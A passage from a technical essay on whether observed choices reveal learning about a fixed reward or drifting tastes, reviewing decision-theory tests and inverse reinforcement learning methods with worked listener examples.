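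### Stationary plans

Frick and colleagues state in their Proposition 6 that inertia is also sufficient. If people who plan ahead in this way satisfy inertia in their period-by-period choices, they choose as learners would. The result assumes that everyone always ranks some pair of options the same way, such as more money over less.

This is a geometric sketch of the reasoning (own derivation). If a person's utility today is not a weighted average, with nonnegative weights, of the utilities she may have tomorrow, then she ranks some pair of options one way today and will certainly rank it the other way tomorrow. Her choices from that pair violate inertia. If today's utility is such an average, an observer can rescale tomorrow's possible utilities so that each one's weight equals its probability. Her period-by-period choices do not reveal the scale, so they are consistent with learning.

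The rescaling breaks down when some of the weights must be zero, so some populations satisfy inertia as worded but cannot be learners (own derivation). Suppose a coin toss decides each listener's mood every week. In a jazz mood, she values an evening of jazz as much as an 80% chance of a fixed prize, and an evening of folk as much as a 40% chance. In a folk mood, these values are reversed. Half of any group keep the same mood from one week to the next, so inertia holds. But a learner's current value for jazz must equal the average of the values she might have later, weighted by their probabilities. If she values jazz at 80% now and might later value it at either 80% or 40%, that average is below 80%.

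The paper's Theorem 3 gives a test that detects this population from people's plans instead of their later choices. Suppose people can commit now to what they will have in each of two periods. A learner never commits to $x$ now and $y$ next period if $x$ both times and $y$ both times are also available. If $x$ seems better to her today, she expects it to seem better on average tomorrow, so she would rather have $x$ twice. Frick and colleagues call this stationary consumption preference. They prove that, among people who plan ahead with correct expectations, it holds exactly for learners, again assuming there is a pair that everyone always ranks the same way.

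Both tests check whether today's utility matches the average of tomorrow's. The swappers fail both, since each would commit to one genre this week and the other next week. The listeners with changing moods fail only the test of plans. In a jazz mood, a listener would choose jazz this week and a 70% chance of the prize next week, because she expects jazz to be worth only a 60% chance of the prize by then.

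If choices fail either test, learning under the stated conditions can't explain them. Choices that pass both tests could still come from drift, because the listeners' twins, whose rewards change at random exactly as the listeners' estimates do, also pass both. The tests therefore detect drift only when it is more predictable than learning allows.

Frick and colleagues define consumption persistence as being at least as likely to choose an option after choosing it last time as after choosing something else. They show that this persistence is a sign of a certain kind of lasting taste, but it neither implies learning nor follows from it.

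Even if tastes drift, some patterns of choice are ruled out in this setting. In the paper's example, two shops sell the same two brands of milk to similar customers, and one shop also stocks a third brand for a week. If 80% of customers buy the first brand in both shops, the third brand took no buyers from it, so the same kinds of people bought the first brand in each shop. The following week, when both shops sell only the original two brands, these two groups of buyers must choose alike. If merely seeing the third brand changed their choices, independently changing tastes could not explain it.

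### What the tests require

The tests need choice frequencies, and inertia fails only if the share of people who stay is exactly zero, which a sample can't establish. Even if the true share were 5%, a sample of 60 people would contain no stayers about 5% of the time (own derivation).

The observer also needs to see choices from varied menus after each history, but past choices can limit which menus people face later. In an example from Frick and colleagues, parents choose between two primary schools, only one of which offers a cheap after-school programme. The observer never sees what parents at that school would do without the programme. If the school allocates places by lottery, however, the observer can infer this from the choices of similar parents who applied and lost.

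Utilities must also change independently of what people choose, which excludes habit and learning by trying. Frick and colleagues explain that their results extend to both if the observer records what people consumed as well as what they chose. Turansick (2024) analyses a dynamic random utility model in which past consumption can affect later choices.

Finally, people's expectations must be correct, because learners who misjudge how often each signal comes can all switch the same way.

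*Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* adds data that can test this last condition. Its observer also sees which objective state occurred, such as whether an employee succeeded at a task or a student got good grades. If beliefs are correct, the frequency of a state among people who made a given choice must be an average of beliefs that would justify that choice. For example, if going to an open-air concert is worth 1 in dry weather and $-1$ in rain, and staying home is worth 0, only people who think dry weather is more than 50% likely should go (own derivation). If it stays dry on just 30% of the evenings they go, their beliefs were wrong.

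The paper shows that with rich enough data an observer can also recover the mistaken beliefs. With repeated rounds of choices, the observer can compare how fast two people learn their tastes. In the paper's example, a student learns during her first years at university which careers she would like. Her taste is then fixed, but her beliefs about which job she will get keep changing.

### Paying for flexibility and for trials

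A person's willingness to pay to keep her options open does not prove that she is learning. The economist David Kreps showed in 1979 how to interpret a preference for larger menus as uncertainty about one's future preferences. In the model of Frick and colleagues, people with evolving utility also value flexibility, because they foresee that their tastes may change.

The listener and her twin would pay exactly the same amount to have access to both genres tomorrow evening instead of jazz alone (own derivation). The listener expects 0.6 from jazz alone. With both genres, she can wait for her signal before choosing. She will then expect 0.86 from jazz, with a probability of 56%, or 0.73 from folk, with a probability of 44%. The average is 0.8, so the flexibility is worth 0.2 to her. The twin foresees that her rewards will move to the same values with the same probabilities, so she also gains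 0.2.

Costly trials are more informative. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, studies a person who learns how much she likes something by consuming it. In his example, Alice can take the bus to work or try Uber, and she thinks she will probably prefer the bus. If she is going to walk to work from tomorrow, she takes the bus today. If she will face the same choice again, she may try Uber today, because what she learns will help her later. Cooke defines experimentation by this reversal. In his model, consuming $c$ now and choosing from the menu $A$ later is worth

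$$E[u(c)] + \delta\,E\left[\max_{a \in A} E[u(a) \mid u(c)]\right],$$

where $\delta$ is the weight on the later choice. The second term is larger when $u(c)$ tells her more about the options in $A$. Trying one thing can also inform her about another, as when a ride with Lyft tells Alice something about Uber.

Suppose the listener knows that jazz gives her 0.6, while folk has a 40% chance of giving her 1 and otherwise gives her 0 (own derivation). Trying folk for one evening lowers her expected reward that evening by 0.2, but raises it by 0.16 on each later evening, because there is a 40% chance that she can then have 1 instead of 0.6. If she doesn't discount the future, trying folk is worthwhile with two evenings left after the trial but not with one. A listener who already knows her present taste, and whose taste changes regardless of what she plays, has no reason to give up 0.2 for an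 evening of folk.

Cooke's model also explains why an observer can learn from how a person values flexibility by varying what she does beforehand. If Alice takes the bus today, she gains nothing from being able to choose Uber tomorrow, because she will have learned nothing new. If she tries Uber today, she wants to keep the option. A person who expects her tastes to change whatever she does today values the option in both cases.

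Trials are not enough to infer learning if consumption itself can change taste. Cooke notes that a related model by Ke allows present consumption to affect later preferences, for example through a liking for variety. Suppose an evening of folk would change the listener's taste for it from 0.4 to 1 with 40% probability, and to 0 otherwise (own derivation). She would then give up the same 0.2 to try folk, for the same later gains, and would return to jazz equally often. Her trial shows that she expects consumption to affect her later choices, but not whether she expects to discover her taste or to change it.

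### Wrong priors and biased updating

If people may have wrong expectations about their signals, most of these restrictions disappear. *Tests of Bayesian Rationality* (Molavi, 2021) gives an example in which everyone's belief in some state rises from 0.5, to 0.8 for a quarter of them and to certainty for the rest. They can still be Bayesian if each of them had expected a 43.75% chance of a signal for the opposite state, which nobody received.

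Bayesian learning still limits how probable reversals can be, but the limit applies to what the person herself expected (own derivation). If a whole population makes ten swings between 0.6 and 0.27, each member can still be a Bayesian with a fixed reward, but each must have started out thinking that such a series had at most a one in a million chance of happening to her. The limit holds for signals of any kind, so being unsure how reliable her signals are does not loosen it. The observer then has to decide whether such badly mistaken expectations are more plausible than a change of taste.

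People also update in biased ways. Augenblick and Rabin examined the forecasts of more than 3,000 people about nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement in beliefs than reduction in uncertainty. They calculate that random errors in the reported beliefs would have to be implausibly large to explain this. The forecasters were reporting probabilities, so a change in tastes is not a plausible explanation either. Excess movement is therefore weak evidence of drift unless the observer has ruled out biased learning.

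In the simple cases that Augenblick and Rabin analyse, overreacting to signals makes beliefs move too much, and underreacting makes them move too little. People seem to do both. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets.

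Another bias can make a learner with a fixed reward look as though her taste never settles. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, model people who give too little weight to their prior beliefs, so their beliefs mainly reflect the latest signals. In an extreme case, a listener forgets everything except her last signal (own derivation). If her signals are right 80% of the time, her belief in jazz is always 0.8 or 0.2. She changes genre on 32% of evenings for life, although the same genre is always better for her. Her expected movement is about 0.115 per evening, so within three evenings the total exceeds 0.25, the most that a Bayesian with any prior can expect over a lifetime.

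An observer who knows the learner's bias can still use part of the test. *Divisible Updating* describes a class of biased learners whose beliefs become a martingale only after a suitable transformation. The observer can test the transformed beliefs, but has to assume the transformation first. If the observer allows any updating rule, no sequence of beliefs can count against learning, because a rule can assign any new belief to any signal.

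The test of plans is more robust (own derivation) because it depends on what a person expects of herself, whether or not she is right. A biased learner also passes it, as long as she believes that her future updating will follow Bayes' rule. If a listener commits to jazz this month and folk the next when she could have had either for both months, ignorance of a fixed taste does not explain her choice, however wrong her prior. She may foresee a change in her taste, or she may like variety, which the model of Frick and colleagues excludes. The test does not detect changes of taste that she does not foresee.

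## What can be recovered if the reward is assumed to be fixed?

An observer who assumes that the reward is fixed, and that the agent learns in a particular way, can treat every change in behaviour as evidence about the reward. If the listener moves from jazz to folk, an observer who assumes that she is improving can infer that folk is the better genre for her. If the observer also knows how she learns, the timing of the move can reveal how much better it is. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) points out that when Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning to AI researchers in 1998, he asked whether one could determine an agent's reward by watching it during learning instead of afterwards.

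### Working backwards from an improvement

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, returned to Russell's question. In their example, Bob watches Alice learn a Japanese board game by playing against her grandfather. Bob speaks no Japanese, so nobody can tell him the rules. He wants to work out the aim of the game and then beat them both. Copying Alice would make him only as good as she is, but the way she corrects her play shows what she is trying to achieve.

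Their learner starts with a policy $\pi_1$ and works out the value $Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)$ of each action, supposing that it will follow $\pi_1$ afterwards. It then moves to a policy that favours the actions with higher values:

$$\pi_2(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)}{\alpha}\right).$$

The constant $\alpha$ does the work of $1/\beta$ in the Boltzmann formula. An observer who knows both policies can reverse the step. The logarithm of $\pi_2$ gives the values, and a correction for what happens later turns them into a reward:

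$$\bar r(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi_2(a \mid s) + \alpha\gamma\, E_{s'}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot \mid s')\big)\right].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on the next step, $s'$ is the next situation, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The result equals the true reward apart from bonuses and matching penalties of the kind described earlier, which do not change the best policy.

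Jacq and colleagues tried this in a small grid. The learner began by moving at random, with a score of $-19.7$, and one update raised its score to 0.72. An agent trained on the recovered reward reached 5.68, the best possible score. In a harder test, the observer saw only 1,000 sampled moves from each policy and assumed the wrong value of $\alpha$, and some of the learners did not follow the assumed rule.

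| Learner's method | Updates observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rule | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than the learner in three cases and slightly worse with Q-learning, where the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. With simulated robots, the observer outperformed the learner on three tasks. On the fourth, which used a hopping robot, it ended up worse than the learner's first observed policy. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the robot fell over so often early in training that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding.

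A single update can't show whether the reward stayed fixed (own derivation). For any two policies that give every action some chance, the formula returns a reward for which the second policy is the right improvement on the first. So if someone's taste has just changed, an observer who sees only one update still recovers a reward, with no sign of the change. Three or more policies provide a test, because under a fixed reward every update should yield the same reward, apart from the harmless bonuses and penalties. Jacq and colleagues fit one reward to all the updates by minimizing the mismatch. A large remaining mismatch could mean that the reward changed, but noisy data or a different learning rule could also produce it.

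The listener's choices on one evening do not affect later evenings, so the value of a genre depends only on its reward, and under the model she reaches her final policy in one update (own derivation). No fixed reward can therefore explain her playing folk on 30% of evenings, then 50%, then 70%. The model describes agents that can already evaluate what they are doing but need time to work out something better, so it suits a chess beginner more than someone finding out what she likes.

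### Following the gradient

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assumed smaller steps. Their learner's policy depends on adjustable numbers $\theta$, and each update moves them in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $\omega$. If $\psi(\theta)$ is the amount of each feature the policy can expect to collect, the update is

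$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_t\, \nabla_\theta \psi(\theta_t)\, \omega,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. The observer looks for the weights that best predict all the updates, by least squares.

Let $\theta$ be the log of the listener's odds of playing folk, and $d$ how much better folk is for her. If she plays folk with probability $p$, the update adds $\eta\,p(1-p)\,d$ to $\theta$ (own derivation). Suppose she goes from 50% folk to 60%, so $\theta$ rises from 0 to 0.405. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 1, the observer infers that $d = 0.405/0.25 = 1.62$ and predicts that the next update will take her to 69%.

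If the observer doesn't know the learning rate, a rate of 2 and a difference of 0.81 fit just as well. Ramponi and colleagues have a version of the method that estimates the rates along with the weights. It does not determine the overall scale of the reward, so they rescale both sets of weights before comparing them.

If the listener instead goes from 50% to 60% and back to 50%, no fixed reward explains both moves, whatever positive learning rates the observer allows. Least squares with a learning rate of 1 for both updates still gives a reward difference of 0.03, so the observer would report that she hardly cares which genre she plays. If the observer lets the reward drift, the same two updates give differences of 1.62 and $-1.69$.

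Ramponi and colleagues tested their method in a grid with five kinds of region, whose true weights were $-3$, $-1$, $-5$, 7 and 0. They recovered the weights from a single update when they could estimate the gradient accurately, and from several when their estimates were noisier. The method also recovered the weights from three learners that did not follow the gradient, and it found a good reward for the hopping robot. The robot comparison with Jacq and colleagues is slightly uneven, because Ramponi and colleagues gave their observer two relevant features, distance moved and effort, while the earlier method had to fit a neural network.

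*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for hand-picked features, but assumes that the observer knows the agent's learning rate and that the rate is small. With a small rate, the policy changes little from one attempt to the next, so the observer can pool neighbouring attempts as if they came from one policy. In the experiment, an agent made 5,000 attempts to cross a grid of 49 squares, and the observer pooled them in groups of 15. A new policy trained on the recovered reward scored 57.8 on average, against 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The first 750 attempts were enough to show the rough shape of the reward. When the observer modelled the agent's policy with a network twice as wide as the real one, the score fell to 46.9.

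The experiment supports the method better than the accompanying theorem does (own derivation). For groups of $B$ attempts, the theorem's bound on the squared error of the estimated policy includes the term

$$\frac{4\gamma(B-1)\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between consecutive policies. The squared error cannot exceed 1 in any case. With the experiment's values, $B = 15$ and $\gamma = 0.999$, the bound is informative only if consecutive policies differ by less than about 0.00002.

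Slow change in a policy is not a sign of learning either, since a slowly drifting taste would also produce it. Nobody knows the listener's learning rate, though an engineer may know a program's.

### When a learner reveals more than an expert

A learner can reveal more about its reward than an agent that has finished learning. Giles and Chan show this with a machine that has two buttons, one of which usually gives an apple and the other a banana. With probability $\varepsilon$, the machine swaps the fruit. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the choice of button makes no difference, so an agent that has finished learning presses them at random and the observer learns nothing about which fruit it likes. A learner that doesn't yet know the buttons are equivalent becomes more likely to repeat a press that brought the fruit it likes and to switch after the other fruit. Its response to the first fruit is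 therefore evidence of which fruit it likes, even though its belief about the buttons is wrong.

In a second test, they built four reward functions that lead an expert to behave identically. After 500 expert demonstrations, the observer still could not tell them apart. When it watched a learner that chose fairly consistently ($\beta = 5$), it became almost certain of the right one. The earlier result that such rewards are indistinguishable in one environment still holds, because it concerns agents that already plan correctly. A learner responds to each reward as it arrives, so bonuses and penalties that cancel out over a whole plan can still affect what it does next.

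Learners revealed more about the reward than experts in only some settings. In a grid of 25 squares, they revealed more when choices were noisy ($\beta = 2$) and less when choices were consistent ($\beta = 10$). In small random environments, a single demonstration by a learner revealed less than one by an expert, but a learner's demonstrations together revealed more than an expert's. This is because a learner's choices change and so give information about many aspects of the reward, while an expert's keep giving information about the same thing.

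The observer in these simulations knows the learning rule, the learner's starting estimates and everything the learner experiences except the rewards. So for each candidate reward, the observer can work out what the learner would have received and how it would have responded. Private signals of the kind described earlier would make this impossible.

Giles and Chan also gave the observer wrong models of the demonstrator. The grid had 25 candidate rewards, so the right one started with a probability of 4%. When the observer mistook a learner for an expert, or an expert for a learner, that probability was barely higher after 181 demonstrations. Mistakes about the details of learning did less harm. One parameter, between 0 and 1, sets how far the learner relies on complete outcomes instead of its own running estimates. When its true value was 0.5, an observer that assumed any value from 0 to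 0.8 still gave the right reward a probability of at least 20%.

They did not test an observer who mistakes drift for learning, but the button example shows what could happen (own derivation). Suppose someone presses the first button, gets an apple, and presses the second button next. A learner who dislikes apples would do this. So would someone who knows that the buttons usually work, wanted an apple, and now wants a banana for a change. An observer who assumes a fixed reward will conclude that even the person who wanted the apple disliked it.

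### How long a learner hesitates

Guo and colleagues asked whether one long record from a single learner can reveal the sizes of its rewards. They studied a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards.

In one of their cases, the learner tries every option in turn and drops an option once its average reward is clearly too low. With $T$ rounds in total and rewards between 0 and 1, it drops an option after $n$ tries if its average is at least $2C$ below the best, where

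$$C = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{n}}.$$

An observer who knows this rule can estimate the difference in reward between the two genres as $2C$. The estimate is smaller the longer the listener keeps trying both. If she follows the rule for 1,000 evenings and drops jazz after trying each genre 100 times, the estimate is 0.74. If she drops it after 400 tries of each, the estimate is 0.37 (own calculation).

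The observer has to know the learner's rule, as Guo and colleagues show with another no-regret learner. This learner chooses at random for a number of rounds fixed in advance, then commits to whichever option did best. The random phase lasts equally long whether the difference in reward is large or small, so the observer can learn almost nothing about the size of the difference from the learner's choices. If the observer knows the form of the first rule but not the constant in $C$, the estimates are right up to a common scale, so the observer can still tell that one option is twice as far behind the best as another.

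Even when the learner's rule is known, no method can keep its expected error below about $1/(16\sqrt{n})$ in all such problems, where $n$ is the expected number of times the learner tries the worse option. For an efficient learner, $n$ grows only like $\ln T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Halving this limit on the error then means raising the number of rounds to the fourth power, so a record of 1,000 rounds would have to grow to a trillion (own calculation). The reward is easier to recover from a less efficient learner, which tries the worse option more often.

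If the reward drifts, the estimate is unrelated to the size of a preference (own derivation). If the listener's twin enjoys alternating between genres until evening 200 and then loses all taste for jazz, the observer will again report a difference of 0.74, which depends only on the date of the change.

### Two learners and three measures

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer who doesn't know the exact learning rule can recover from their two types of learner, no-regret and Boltzmann-rational. The observer predicts a reward function $R_t$ at each step, and the total error over $T$ steps should grow more slowly than $T$.

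They measure the error in three ways. The weakest, best-response loss, is the true reward lost by taking the action that looks best under $R_t$. The second compares the Boltzmann choice probabilities under $R_t$ with those under the true reward, using the KL divergence. The strictest compares the rewards themselves, for example by the largest error in any action's reward. Their results are:

| What the observer has to match | No-regret learner | Boltzmann-rational learner |
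|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible, with loss at most $1 + f(T)$ | Conjectured |
| The choice probabilities | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The sizes of the rewards | Impossible in general | Possible by averaging |

Here $f(T)$ is a limit on the learner's total regret. The same pattern holds with many situations, except that the first bound becomes $|S| + f(T)$, where $|S|$ is the number of situations.

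The observer can match a no-regret learner's best action by copying the learner's previous action, as in the proof described earlier. The first guess is arbitrary and loses at most 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. After that, the observer's loss at each step equals the learner's regret at the step before, so the total is at most $1 + f(T)$.

The impossibility results use the earlier case of a learner that always takes the same action. If the listener plays jazz every evening, her rewards for jazz and folk could be 1 and 0, or 0.5 and 0.5. Each evening, the observer's prediction is at least 0.25 away from one of these pairs. Over 100 evenings, the total error is therefore at least 25 for one of the pairs, and it grows in proportion to $T$. An observer who assumes that she has no regret in the long run still cannot tell from her choices how much she dislikes what she avoids.

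An observer can estimate the differences between rewards by watching a Boltzmann-rational learner, because the learner keeps choosing worse actions some of the time. The observer calculates how often the learner has chosen each action so far and uses the Boltzmann formula to find the rewards that would produce those shares. If the listener has played jazz 73% of the time and $\beta$ is 5, the observer estimates that her reward for jazz is 0.2 higher than her reward for folk. Her early choices reflect poor estimates, but they count for less in the average as she makes more choices. When the total error in the learner's estimates grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster.

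The bound also contains the factor $1/\kappa_t$, where $\kappa_t$ is the smallest probability or observed share of any action. With $\beta = 5$ and a difference in reward of 1, the worse genre has a probability of 0.67%, so the factor is about 150. The guarantee applies only after the learner has tried every action, and the observer has to know $\beta$.

Under the conjectures for the Boltzmann-rational learner, some method keeps the error in choice probabilities to the order of $\beta\sqrt{|A|T}$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, with a similar bound for many situations. For a single repeated choice, a weaker guarantee already follows from averaging (own derivation). If no predicted reward is wrong by more than $e$, choosing the action with the highest predicted reward loses at most $2e$, and the KL divergence is at most $2\beta e$. The total loss and total KL divergence therefore grow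 more slowly than $T$ whenever the total error in the predicted rewards does. It remains open whether one can remove the factor $1/\kappa_t$ and cover the period before the learner has tried every action.

### Copying under both accounts

Copying the agent's last action also works when the reward changes, provided the agent always takes the best action for its current reward $R_t$ (own derivation). Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward changes $D$ times. If the reward has not changed since the last step, the last action is still optimal and the observer loses nothing. The observer loses at most 1 on the first guess and at most 1 each time the reward changes, so the total loss is at most $1 + D$.

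The same argument covers an agent that makes mistakes while its reward changes. Let $f(T)$ now limit its total regret, measured at each step against the reward it has at the time. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\max_a R_t(a) - R_t(a_{t-1})\right] \le 1 + D + f(T),$$

where $a_0$ is the observer's first guess. A learner with a fixed reward has $D = 0$, which gives the bound of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. An agent that always acts well has $f(T) = 0$.

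Suppose the listener changes genre three times in 100 evenings. An observer who copies her choice from the evening before can predict what she will play tonight without deciding which account is true. These predictions are wrong on three evenings, and perhaps also on the first. The observer loses at most 11 if the listener is a learner whose regret is at most $\sqrt{T}$, and at most 4 if her taste changed three times and she always followed it.

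Copying fails when the best action changes often. If her taste reverses every evening, the observer is wrong every evening. Frequent small changes do less harm, because at each step the observer loses at most twice the largest change in any reward since the previous step. Suppose her reward for jazz falls from 1 to 0 in a hundred steps of 0.01. Counting the changes gives a useless bound of 101 on the observer's total loss, but adding up their sizes gives a bound of 3.

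The observer does need to separate the accounts to recover the sizes of the rewards. Suppose a listener with $\beta = 5$ has rewards of 0.6 for jazz and 0.4 for folk, and knows these rewards well. A second listener is identical except that her two rewards swap after 500 evenings. The table gives the observer's approximate best-response loss over 1,000 evenings (own derivation).

| Observer's method | Fixed reward | Reward reverses halfway |
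|---|---|---|
| Copy the last choice | 54 | 54 |
| Average all choices so far | Close to 0 | Nearly 100 |

Whether the reward is fixed or reverses, copying the last choice gives the worse genre 27% of the time. Averaging all the choices removes this noise if the reward is fixed. If the reward reverses, the average still favours jazz for almost the whole second half, and at the end it suggests that the twin likes both genres equally, which was never true. An observer who expects changes can give more weight to recent choices, as the constant step size does in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), but then has to make an assumption about how fast the reward changes.

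Forecasts beyond the next choice also depend on whether the reward is assumed to be fixed. *Multiagent Learning from Learners* extends the method of Jacq and colleagues to several agents. Each agent recovers the others' rewards and uses them to predict how their policies will improve next, which is sensible if the rewards stay the same. The gradient learner who went from 50% to 60% folk should reach 69% after the next update and eventually approach 100%. A twin whose taste drifted to the same 60% could stay there or go back.

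### Recovering beliefs instead of rewards

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, recover the learner's beliefs about the rewards rather than the true rewards. They argue that without further information, a learner's actions can reveal only these beliefs about reward.

Their learner has an estimate $\mu_a$ of the reward of each action and an uncertainty $\sigma_a$ about it. It chooses action $a$ with probability

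$$q_a = v\left(\frac{\mu_a - \kappa}{\sigma_a}\right),$$

where $v$ is a known increasing function and the number $\kappa$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer knows the learner's initial uncertainty and how noisy the rewards are. Since $\sigma_a$ then depends only on which actions the learner has taken, the observer can calculate it and invert $v$ to find the differences between the estimates.

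The inversion becomes unstable as the learner settles on one choice. Suppose $v$ is the cumulative normal curve and the listener's uncertainty about each genre is 0.5. If she plays folk with probability 69%, she believes it is better by 0.50, and at 70% the difference is 0.52. At 99% it is 2.33, and at 99.9% it is 3.09 (own calculation). Once she plays folk almost every evening, a tiny error in the measured probability greatly changes the inferred difference. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the learner is still exploring.

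The observer also needs an estimate of each choice probability, which a single choice cannot provide. In one experiment, the learner updated its beliefs only after every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, so that the observer could count how often the learner took each action between updates. A listener choosing once an evening would have to keep the same beliefs for more than a year to provide 500 choices. Inverting one learner with the function $v$ of another produced an error that did not disappear but stayed bounded.

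An observer who uses this method on the listener's twin gets the same numbers, but for the twin they are changing rewards. The learner's model restricts how the numbers can change, and the observer can check whether they follow those restrictions (own derivation). If the listener sees the genres as unrelated and learns only by playing them, her estimate of folk cannot change while she plays only jazz. Her estimates should also become steadier. If her initial uncertainty and the noise in each evening are both 1, then after 98 evenings of folk, the next one moves her estimate by only a hundredth of the difference between what she expected and what she got. A large late change is therefore evidence against this kind of learner, though not against one who also reads reviews.

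### Why nobody can check convergence

The general guarantees for learners assume that either average regret or the average error in the learner's estimates goes to zero over time. As noted earlier, no finite log can test this. Assuming a specific rate helps only if the observer also knows its constant (own derivation). Suppose the observer assumes that total regret over $T$ evenings is at most $C\sqrt{T}$. With rewards between 0 and 1, regret over 100 evenings cannot exceed 100, so every possible log of that length satisfies the bound with $C = 10$.

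A long period without changes is weak evidence that the reward is fixed (own derivation). Suppose the observer considers two possibilities equally likely. Either the listener has finished learning and will never change genre again, or her taste has a 1% chance of changing each evening. After 50 evenings without a change, the probability that she has finished learning is only 62%. After 300 evenings it is 95%. But if the second possibility is instead a 0.1% chance of changing each evening, the probability after 300 evenings is only 57%.

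A late change does not show that she failed to converge, either. One learner that Guo and colleagues study uses the upper-confidence-bound rule, which adds a bonus to the estimated reward of options the learner has rarely tried. The learner therefore keeps returning to worse options, at longer and longer intervals. If the number of returns in $T$ rounds grows like $\ln T$, about a third as many occur between rounds 1,000 and 10,000 as in the first 1,000. An evening of jazz after years of folk could be one of these returns, or the first sign that her taste has changed.

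## What can be recovered if the reward is allowed to change?

As shown earlier, if the reward may differ at every step, an observer can always find a sequence of rewards that fits the observed choices, and usually a great many sequences fit. To get a single answer, the observer has to assume something about how rewards change, such as that they change slowly or that the same few keep coming back.

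### A separate reward for every step

For agents that value variety in their choices, one formula gives all the sequences of rewards that fit. As Shehab and colleagues explain, if the policy $\pi_t$ gives every action some chance, the rewards that make it optimal are

$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\,E[\nu_{t+1}(s')].$$

Here $\nu_t(s)$ is the value of being in situation $s$ at time $t$, and $\gamma$ is the weight on the next step. The observer can choose any values before the end of the record, and each choice gives exactly one sequence of rewards. In a grid with 25 squares, five actions and 50 steps, the rewards are 6,250 numbers. Even an observer who knows the exact policy can choose 1,250 values freely (own calculation).

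This freedom is harmless for the listener, because her choice one evening does not affect later ones. The difference between her two rewards at each time is then the logarithm of her odds of playing jazz. But her listening record contains only one choice per evening. To estimate a probability, the observer has to pool choices made at different times or by different agents, and needs a reason to think the rewards behind those choices are related.

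### Slow change and shared goals

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assume that an animal has a few goals whose importance changes slowly. A goal map $u_k(s)$ gives the reward of each place under goal $k$, and a weight $\alpha_{k,t}$ gives the strength of that goal at time $t$:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s), \qquad \alpha_{k,t} = \alpha_{k,t-1} + \varepsilon_{k,t}, \qquad \varepsilon_{k,t} \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

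With 25 places and 50 steps, a separate reward for each place and time would need 1,250 numbers, while two maps and their weights need 150. Ashwood and colleagues choose the number of maps and the size of $\sigma$ by testing predictions on trajectories left out of the fit. In a simulation with 200 trajectories, they recovered a "home" map, a "water" map and the changing weights of both. A model with three maps predicted equally well, so the number of goals remained uncertain. The method identifies the rewards at each step only up to an added constant, and it cannot distinguish a map from one twice as large with half the weight.

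Assuming that the reward changes slowly can make a sudden change look gradual (own derivation). Suppose the probability that the listener plays folk jumps overnight from 10% to 90%, which raises the difference in her rewards by 4.4. The random-walk assumption lowers the log probability of a path by each evening's squared change divided by $2\sigma^2$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, this lowers the log probability by 968 if the whole change happens in one evening, but by only 19 if it is spread evenly over 50 evenings. Unless the choices around the jump are very informative, the observer will report a gradual change.

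The fewest-features criterion of Shehab and colleagues keeps the shared goal maps but drops the assumption of slow change. They put the rewards for all times side by side as the columns of a matrix and look for the matrix of lowest rank, which needs the fewest maps:

$$\min\ \text{rank}\,[\,r_0 \;\; r_1 \;\cdots\; r_{T-1}\,] \quad \text{among rewards that explain the policy.}$$

This problem is hard to solve directly, so Shehab and colleagues minimised the sum of the matrix's singular values instead. The matrix doesn't uniquely determine the individual maps. For example, "home plus water" and "home minus water" can replace "home" and "water" if the weights change to match. They therefore aligned the recovered maps with the true ones before comparing them.

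They also tested whether the recovered rewards predict behaviour in new surroundings. The table gives log-likelihood scores, where higher is better.

| Reward | Grid with blocked passages | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True changing reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Fewest maps | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Slowly changing weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| One fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The method with the fewest maps came close to the true reward in both grids. Slowly changing weights did worse than a fixed reward in one grid, so allowing the reward to change does not guarantee better predictions elsewhere.

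*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also recovers changing weights on shared features. It divides behaviour into recurring patterns, then works out the reward weights behind them. The second step is practical only when the animal moves among a limited set of places, as in a maze.

### A few rewards that recur

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume that an animal jumps between $K$ reward functions. If $z_t$ is the reward in force at time $t$, then

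$$P(z_t = j \mid z_{t-1} = i) = \Lambda_{ij}, \qquad P(a \mid s, z_t) \propto e^{Q_{z_t}(s,a)}.$$

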